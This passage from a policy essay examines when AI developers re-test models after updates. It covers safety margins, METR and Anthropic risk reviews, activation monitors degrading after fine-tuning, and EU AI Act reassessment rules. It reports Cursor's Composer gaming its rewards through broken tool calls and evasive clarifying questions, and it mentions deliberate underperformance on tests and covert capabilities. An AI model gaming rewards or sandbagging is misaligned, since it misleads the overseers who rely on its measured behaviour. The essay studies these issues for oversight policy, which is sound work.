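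The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. The prompts are harmless fragments, so a provider could loosen its filter for questions about explosives without changing the answers to these prompts. Adding a tool, or making a change that applies only in another country, could also leave those answers the same. A provider that recognised the prompts could deliberately keep its answers to them constant while changing its answers to others. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but accept that fingerprinting can't prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to hide a change.

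These methods also compare a service only with its own past. To compare it with the model tested for release, someone would have to record reference answers from the tested version. An auditor with access before release could record them and repeat the queries on release day, provided the tests used the version meant for the public.

### A model that keeps learning in use

The weights of ChatGPT and similar products stay fixed between updates. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has come closer to continuous learning with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Composer doesn't learn during a conversation, but a programmer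 may use several versions in one day.

Live trials of an earlier Composer version showed modest gains from the method. Users kept slightly more of the model's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor was discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model began making broken tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it started asking users clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second behavior because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

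Cursor runs each new version through automatic tests before release, mainly to catch any loss of performance. At its fastest rate, it could release more than thirty versions in a week, which is about as long as the Frontier Model Forum allows for one assessment of dangerous capabilities.

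## How do developers allow for later gains and decide when to test again?

Cursor is an extreme case, but other developers also change their products faster than they can fully assess them. They can allow for later capability gains when they interpret a test result, and they can decide in advance what should prompt another test. A developer that tests less often has to allow for larger gains.

### Safety margins

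A safety margin is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. Suppose the maker of the coding model thinks the danger begins when a model can carry out attacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. If the developer strengthens its safeguards only when a test shows 40 hours, the model may have passed that level some time before the test. If the developer acts at 10 hours, it has a fourfold margin, which has to cover any rise in the model's capability before the next test, plus any capability the last test missed.

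Developers can choose the factor by looking at past gains. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, began in 2023 with a sixfold buffer. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a developer uses three times the computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly passed one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next.

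A factor of 1.5 leaves little room for improvements by outsiders. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 raised a model's score more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, at least on the tests chosen by the enhancements' inventors. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. Testers would instead estimate future gains informally.

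A developer could also forecast the gains. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, extended the 2023 survey to estimate how quickly post-training enhancements add up over time. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, particularly on tests of dangerous capabilities, because an average over ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to those capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it hard to set a confident bound on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

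Redwood Research describes an approach that depends less on forecasting. The developer hires a team at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model, and has the team try to misuse it. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably be more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try, and outnumber them. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

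This comparison holds only for current conditions, so the developer has to repeat it as scaffolds and training methods improve. The contractors can keep up with the attackers by reading the same published research. As long as the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, the developer can respond if a repeat test shows a dangerous improvement.

Both parts of this argument fail for open weights. Anyone can work on a downloaded model for years, and no hired team can match the whole machine-learning research community over that time. If a later test finds a dangerous capability, the developer can't withdraw the copies. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst case, but it could use only the techniques available in 2025. The margin for an open release has to cover all later improvements from the start, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

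### A verdict meant to last six months

In November 2025, METR published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that was also meant to cover later models. It covered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human control. METR did not assess misuse or biological weapons.

METR reached its verdict in four steps:

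1. It measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with earlier progress.
2. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier.
3. It projected each combination forward and took the 97.5th percentile as a pessimistic case. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.
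4. It compared the projection with what the two dangers would require. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would not be enough.

The last step relies more on judgement than measurement. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR had also found that agents do worse on messy real work than on benchmarks. And if checking a model's code takes people more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it themselves, the model can't make them ten times faster.

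METR found that likely sources of error made little difference. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. The model did much worse in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in METR's.

In reaching this verdict, METR assumed that there would be no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not suppressed the relevant capabilities, had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance. METR did not verify these assurances, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the publication.

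The pessimistic projection of 13 hours 25 minutes was also close to the longest horizon METR's tasks could measure, so METR would have needed harder tasks to check the forecast later if progress had been that fast. METR estimated this limit by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task. The combined results gave a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considered the method biased upwards.

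*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. That is well past the 20 hours METR had used as its outer limit, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the task sets differ. The new figures don't show that METR's earlier verdict was wrong, since it covered only six months, but anyone still relying on it a year later would have been using an expired result.

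Other assessments limit their validity by scope or by date. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its conclusions about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents used inside four AI companies, has an assessment window of one month. A date is easier to apply than a scope, which requires somebody to decide whether each new model falls within it, but a scope can stay valid for longer, and conditions may change before a set date.

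### What makes a company test again

Anthropic has changed its re-testing rule twice since 2023, and the changelog gives its reasons in unusual detail.

| In force from | When Anthropic reassesses |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements |
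| February 2026 | In a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |

Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024 because the three-month deadline had led its teams to run evaluations often instead of making them thorough. That is a fair reason, since a rushed test with poor elicitation can do harm by producing a reassuring result that people then rely on. When it made this change, Anthropic also replaced its rule of using 1% of computation for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort of likely attackers.

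The February 2026 rewrite dropped the fourfold trigger. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and assesses their overall risk after safeguards. Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model, but publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule. It wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months.

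Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

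Both triggers depend on what Anthropic judges to be significant. Both also concern models, so neither applies when an old model gets a better scaffold or a larger inference budget. The 2024 rule, by contrast, expressly counted the months in which post-training enhancements accumulated. The next Risk Report should still cover the old model, but Anthropic may assess similar models as a group, so it does not have to run new tests on each one.

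Some readers saw the rewrite as a retreat from firm promises. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. A numerical trigger is weaker than it looks if the company can rewrite it, but it does let outsiders see when the company has missed a deadline. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has been too slow to call a model "significantly more capable".

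OpenAI also moved away from testing at set multiples of compute. Its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations after every twofold increase in effective compute. The April 2025 revision relies more on judgement. It covers new frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. It also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as new features, fine-tuning access or the release of its weights, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies as a result.

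In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 it replaced those figures with regular testing and an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Microsoft, by contrast, committed in its February 2025 framework to repeating a quick assessment at least every six months to check for gains from fine-tuning and tools.

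These companies may have changed the wording of their rules since, but each rule has a different advantage. OpenAI's most directly covers a new tool or form of access, if someone at OpenAI recognises the change as significant. Microsoft's fixed interval can catch improvements made by outsiders, such as a published scaffold, that no one at the company noticed. Google DeepMind's alert threshold makes the link between the margin and the interval explicit. Ideally, a developer would use all three.

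### Late tests and missed gaps

The best-documented lapses come from Anthropic's first year under its policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four, which it disclosed in October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because teams were still improving their elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also replaced some tasks named in the policy without updating it.

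Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay mattered least, especially if the extra time improved the tests. The missing buffer was more serious, because the policy relied on that buffer to keep models safe between tests. An outsider could have noticed the delay from the dates alone, but would have needed to see the test design to notice the missing buffer.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report itself, Anthropic disclosed a longer gap in August 2026. Its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The commentary also describes a retroactive downgrade in Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

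The gap lasted eleven months, longer than any interval in the table above, so a schedule alone did not prevent it. A capability test would not have found it either, because capability testers usually work without the filters. Finding it required someone to check whether the safeguards were running on the traffic they were supposed to cover.

### How much can change between tests

A little arithmetic shows how large a margin has to be for a given interval. If capability doubles every *d* months, models at level *M* today will reach a threshold *T* after

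$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{M}\right)$$

months. A developer that tests every Δ months therefore needs a margin of at least

$$\frac{T}{M} = 2^{\Delta/d}.$$

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In METR's longer-term trend, which it still used as one of its comparisons in late 2025, they doubled every 7 months. The table shows how much time horizons would grow between tests at each rate.

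| Months between tests | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

In the earlier example, where the danger begins at 40 hours, a developer that tests every six months would have to act at about 12.6 hours, and one that tests once a year at 4 hours.

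*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, capabilities grow as much in three months as they previously did in six, so a testing interval set in months can become too long even if the policy stays the same. Anthropic had good reasons for lengthening its interval from three months to six in 2024, but it now has to allow for much larger gains between tests.

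Publication adds a delay, because Anthropic's policy lets a Risk Report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days earlier. If the next report appears six months later, readers will by then be relying on information up to seven months old. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is long enough for almost fourfold growth. When Anthropic releases a stronger model, system cards and the extra analyses should cover much of the difference.

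Measurement error also uses up part of the margin. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of METR's confidence interval was 2.2 times its best estimate, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the current rate. A developer that wants to allow for an error that large in a six-month schedule needs a factor of almost 7 instead of 3.2.

#### Successive models and fixed models

METR gets the 3.6-month figure by comparing new models with older ones, so we can't infer from it that a model released in January will be three times as capable by July with the same weights.

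The rate helps a company decide how often to reassess its whole range of models, including unreleased ones that its staff already use. For one released model, the timing should depend on how much scaffolds, tools, computation and fine-tuning could add to its capabilities before the next test. These gains often come in jumps. When AISI raised its token limit twentyfold, for example, its time-horizon estimate for the strongest models rose about sevenfold. That is as large as ten months of progress at METR's rate, though AISI measures time horizons differently and its higher estimate is uncertain.

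Re-testing a fixed model only on a set schedule therefore works poorly. A sensible developer would also re-test when it raises a usage limit, adds a tool or sees outsiders publish a much better scaffold. Some of these changes happen several times a week, though, so re-testing after every one is difficult.

### The cost of testing every change

Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan (2026) counted how often developers release new versions of five coding scaffolds, as summarised in *Don't Blame the LLM*. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool 12.4, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10 and OpenHands CLI 1.5.

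Running five attempts at each of AISI's cyber tasks costs about $3,550. Doing this for every Codex release, at an average of 12.4 releases a week, would cost about $44,000 a week, or $2.3 million a year. A leading AI company could afford that for one model and one product, so money is not the main obstacle to running some test on each release.

Expert time is much scarcer. The Frontier Model Forum says that even automated comparisons with earlier models can take days, and that a close examination can take two weeks. In the most realistic tests, novices try to carry out a simulated attack with and without the model. These tests need so many people that the Forum doubts they can be run for every model. At a dozen releases a week, about two dozen newer versions would come out during a two-week assessment.

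Most new scaffold releases probably don't justify testing again. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive versions of Qwen Code on 50 software repairs. The share solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend, although token use nearly doubled. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of that range, but the result is still evidence against the assumption that each new scaffold version makes a model more capable.

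The developers' ordinary software checks missed every decline in quality that the study documented, because they test whether the code works, not how the model behaves inside it. The checks were therefore not a substitute for re-testing. Changes to the connection with the model, and to what the scaffold keeps in its working record, were most likely to cause problems, while changes to plug-ins were usually harmless. A developer could use these patterns to decide which releases need a proper test.

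### Testing part of the system

Partial re-testing means repeating only the tests that a change is likely to affect, and doing more if the results look unusual. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version of this for new models, in which developers first run quick automated benchmarks. If a model shows only a small, expected improvement over one they have already assessed, they may stop there. A large jump leads to closer testing, and an unexpectedly low score can too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

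The same approach could work for updates, but small gains can add up. Suppose a developer accepts any update that is no more than 10% more capable than the version before it. After twelve such updates, the model could be 3.1 times as capable as the last version that had a full assessment, even though each update passed its comparison. This is an example of the problem Reynolds describes, in which each step of an argument has support but the whole chain does not. The developer can avoid it by comparing each update with the last fully assessed version. Anthropic's trigger for extra analyses similarly compares a new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed in public.

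The Forum warns that benchmarks may miss a new kind of skill, such as using a computer, even in a model that scores lower on older tests, so new abilities need separate attention. Experts then have to decide whether the skill removes an obstacle to causing serious harm.

#### Which safeguards need checking first?

Changing a model can stop some of its safeguards from working properly. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studies activation monitors, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals to detect, for example, harmful requests. They take little compute to run and can detect signals that don't appear in the text. But developers train each monitor on a particular version of a model, and an update may change the internal signals.

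Duan trained monitors for four purposes on two small open models, then tested the same monitors, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update to the models. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random example of what it should detect than to a random example of something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

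Storing the weights at lower precision caused big drops in the monitor's performance in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. In 13.75% of the fine-tuning cases, the monitor's AUC fell below 0.7, a level Duan considered unusable.

Big drops were also more common in some of the four monitors than in others. The monitor for private personal information had one in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the monitor that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Fine-tuning a model's refusals left this second monitor fairly stable, so a developer can't assume that an update will do the most damage to the monitor most closely related to what the update changes.

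An average can understate the practical effect. The monitor for harmful requests lost only 0.024 of AUC in the median case. But when Duan set it to raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests it caught fell by 10 percentage points. A company with millions of users would need a similarly strict limit on false alarms, so it should re-test the monitor at the setting it uses.

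Duan then tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model, using facts about the update and measurements from the original model. The predictions were better than simple averages from past cases in three of four trials, including one on a type of update the predictor had never seen. They were good enough to help decide which monitors to check first, but monitors with a low predicted risk still need to be checked.

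The damage was often easy to repair. In a targeted trial, realigning the updated model's internal signals with the old ones fixed all 111 damaged cases without any newly labelled examples. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the information the monitors needed rather than erasing it.

The two models have about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and one of the monitors used artificial examples. Much larger models may behave differently, and the findings don't cover filters that read only text or refusals trained into the model. Duan recommends checking the monitors after any fine-tuning and using prediction only to decide which to check first. That is still a sensible default for this kind of safeguard.

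### Reassurance from limited capability

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a safety case can depend on recent capability tests. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

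METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

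The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capability is sound while the limits last. It may be the best kind available, because a model that can't carry out a harmful plan is safe in that respect whatever its inclinations. But developers are working to remove those limits, so each new model can weaken the argument even if no safeguard fails and no model behaves worse. An argument based on effective monitoring would also need updating, but it could still hold as capability rose if the monitoring improved too.

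Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to rely heavily on a model's limited capabilities when the risk first becomes plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to need more evidence about monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and the models' tendency to deceive. METR's doubts about the August report concern these other kinds of evidence.

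It can also be hard to tell when the early stage has ended. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold acts as a safety margin, but it gives a developer extra time only if someone recognises when a model crosses it.

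It is getting harder to tell how well models can automate research. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this ability have saturated, meaning models score too highly for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic's main threshold for this risk now depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that likely include automation, and the company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. Outsiders have less evidence to judge from, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors.

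Outside review also takes time. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That conclusion covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview had already appeared in April. METR's November review came 113 days after the July date that Anthropic's assessment applied to, slightly longer than one doubling takes at METR's current rate.

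## Which changes oblige a developer by law to test again?

A company can rewrite its own voluntary re-testing rule, as Anthropic has done twice, but a law is harder to change and breaking it can lead to a fine. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on changes after release, with one set for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed shorter laws aimed at the largest developers.

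None of these laws requires a new test after every change, and most let the company decide which changes matter.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before release, the provider (usually the company that sells the system under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets requirements including accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

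A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a change after release is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on another company's model. The firm requests the model by an alias, and the alias starts pointing to a different snapshot, which ranks older applicants lower. The definition can cover this change even though the firm didn't make it. If the firm had not planned for the switch and the new rankings affect compliance, it needs a new assessment, but it may well not notice the switch.

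Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance in the original assessment and the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The definition of a substantial modification has a similar effect for other systems, since it excludes anything the provider foresaw or planned. The hiring firm could therefore write into its first assessment that it will switch to newer snapshots if they pass a particular test for age bias. That is reasonable if the test is good, but it also gives providers a reason to write their plans as broadly as they can. Medical regulators have more experience with such plans.

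Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for instance by using an ordinary chatbot to screen applicants.

These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in its 2026 amendments because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

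Systems already on the market by then get a grace period until the provider makes a significant change to the design, though the Act sets a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. A hiring system released in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. Its provider would have a good reason to leave the design unchanged or to describe each change as minor.

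### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The other set of EU rules covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses these risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must assess and reduce them throughout the model's life.

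The Act gives few details of how to do this. Those are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and whatever the same company does to it afterwards is a further stage of the same model. On the Commission's reading, if a company changed a model on the EU market as much as further training changed Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, it would still have one model, despite the new name.

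A developer's legal duty to test a model again depends on how much the model's capabilities and risks have changed, not on whether the developer has renamed it.

#### Lighter tests at trigger points

Between full assessments, companies that sign the Code run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they choose. They can define these by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute or the tools a model can use. Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

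Under Measure 1.2, the results of these lighter tests can lead to a broader assessment or a full one. The tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, so it is practical to run them often, but a reassuring result is weaker evidence.

The kinds of trigger are only examples, so one developer might test whenever it doubles the inference budget, while another might test only on fixed dates and miss the same change for months. The AI Office could object that testing only on fixed dates is not appropriate, but it would have to justify that objection.

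#### Full reassessment

Before releasing a model, signatories carry out a full assessment. They identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Once they consider the risks acceptable, they explain why to the AI Office in a Model Report.

Measure 7.6 requires them to repeat the process and update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. It gives five examples of such grounds:

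1. A condition has come about that the developer had listed in its report as one that would invalidate the explanation.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
3. People are using the model, or building it into AI systems, in materially different ways.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
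5. Better test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

On paper, this rule covers almost everything that can make a release test out of date, including changes by outsiders. It is much wider than the rules in most company policies. Its weakness is the word "materially", which the Code does not define. The developer is the first to interpret it, and would also have to pay for the new assessment and perhaps delay a product.

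The conditions in the developer's own report could help settle whether a change is material. Suppose the developer of the coding model writes that the risk is acceptable as long as no public scaffold lets the model complete a 20-hour attack unaided. If such a scaffold appears, the developer can't easily argue that nothing material has happened. But the Code lets developers word these conditions themselves, and it would be much harder to hold a developer to a condition that mentions only "a significant increase in cyber capability".

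If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the full reassessment before it releases the change. In other cases, it must finish it within a "reasonable" time after it learns of the problem.

A full reassessment can be slow. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and at its average rate OpenAI's Codex tool would have about 50 releases in that time. Signatories can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and most scaffold releases would probably not count as material. Even so, a company that ships updates every week has a strong incentive to conclude that each one is too small to be material.

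#### The six-month update and its exceptions

Signatories must also update the Model Report at least every six months for each of their most capable models on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

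The six-month schedule is useful because it does not depend on anyone noticing a change, but it applies only to a company's most capable models. An older model with weaker safeguards, which an attacker may prefer, drops out once stronger models replace it. The developer would then have to reassess it only if one of the grounds in Measure 7.6 applied.

The first exception also leaves unclear whether a better scaffold published by an outsider counts as a change to the model. A developer could argue that it does not, and skip the update. The AI Office could reply that it does, because the Code includes access to tools among a model's means of acting.

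A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must allow for uncertainty in the comparison.

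A model that qualifies also needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. This saves a lot of work on small, weaker versions of an assessed model, where a full set of outside tests would reveal very little.

The reference model must normally have completed the full process, but a model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify without it. Either way, the developer must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

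The Code allows signatories to disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk. It doesn't clearly prevent a developer from using each slightly stronger model as the reference for the next. Small gains could then add up, although each model would still need its own report.

### What the Commission can enforce

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support for the Code, and Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

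For signatories, the Commission checks mainly whether they keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

According to the European Union's 2026 amendments, codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not give signatories a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assumed they were complying. CSET had overstated the effect of signing by saying that it gave this presumption. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. A signatory that skips a reassessment breaks its commitment, but the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself to fine it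 for this.

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to evaluate models may matter most for changes after release, because it can test the model a company is serving now without waiting for the company to decide that an update was material. The Commission will need enough skilled staff for this. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

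Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions from the same company as the same model, so a model released before August 2025 may keep the later deadline even if the company has updated it since then.

### When does an outsider become responsible?

The European Commission uses a different criterion when somebody other than the original developer modifies a general-purpose model. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

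For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. For a model of this size, that is less than 10²³ operations, or less than a thirtieth of the threshold. Scaffolds need no training, so no scaffold can reach the threshold, however much it improves the model's capabilities. Running a finished model for longer doesn't count as training either.

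The rule is easier to picture in terms of data. Training computation *C* is roughly proportional to the number of parameters *N* times the number of training tokens *D*. If a modifier trains the same network on a further *D*ₘ tokens, then

$$\frac{C_m}{C} \approx \frac{N D_m}{N D} = \frac{D_m}{D}.$$

A modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or more than 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. By comparison, Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o misaligned. Maiwald and colleagues largely undid the effect of data filtering on their protein model with about 0.4% as many tokens as it had in pretraining, which is 75 times below the threshold. However, a protein model would not count as general-purpose.

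The European Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid treating small models unfairly, since a given amount of fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model. This is a sound reason to adjust for the number of parameters, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should also rise with the amount of original training data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can remove a model's refusals whether it was trained on 5 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

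The threshold also gives odd results for very large models. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an outsider could use another 3 × 10²⁵ to train it further without becoming its provider under the indicative test. A company that used the same amount to train a new model from scratch would reach three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the outsider can't find out or estimate how many operations the original training took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

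A modifier who crosses the threshold with such a model takes on the full duties of a provider, including risk assessment, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission accepts that few modifications may cross it at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* page describes such cases as exceptional. Companies that do large amounts of reinforcement learning on open-weight models are the most likely to be affected.

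There are good reasons not to set the threshold very low. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on its own bug reports can't run a full assessment of biological and cyber risks, and thousands of firms do something similar. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines that contain it aren't binding. The Commission could still argue that a modification that used much less compute had significantly changed a model's risk, although its public explanations give modifiers little reason to expect this.

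If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for the model. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller ones in its own assessment. When someone fine-tunes a model through a company's interface, the company may count as the modifier because it controls the weights. These rules make sense when the company hosts the model and can withdraw it. After an open-weight release, the provider can reassess the risk but can't do much about the copies other people hold.

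### The American state laws

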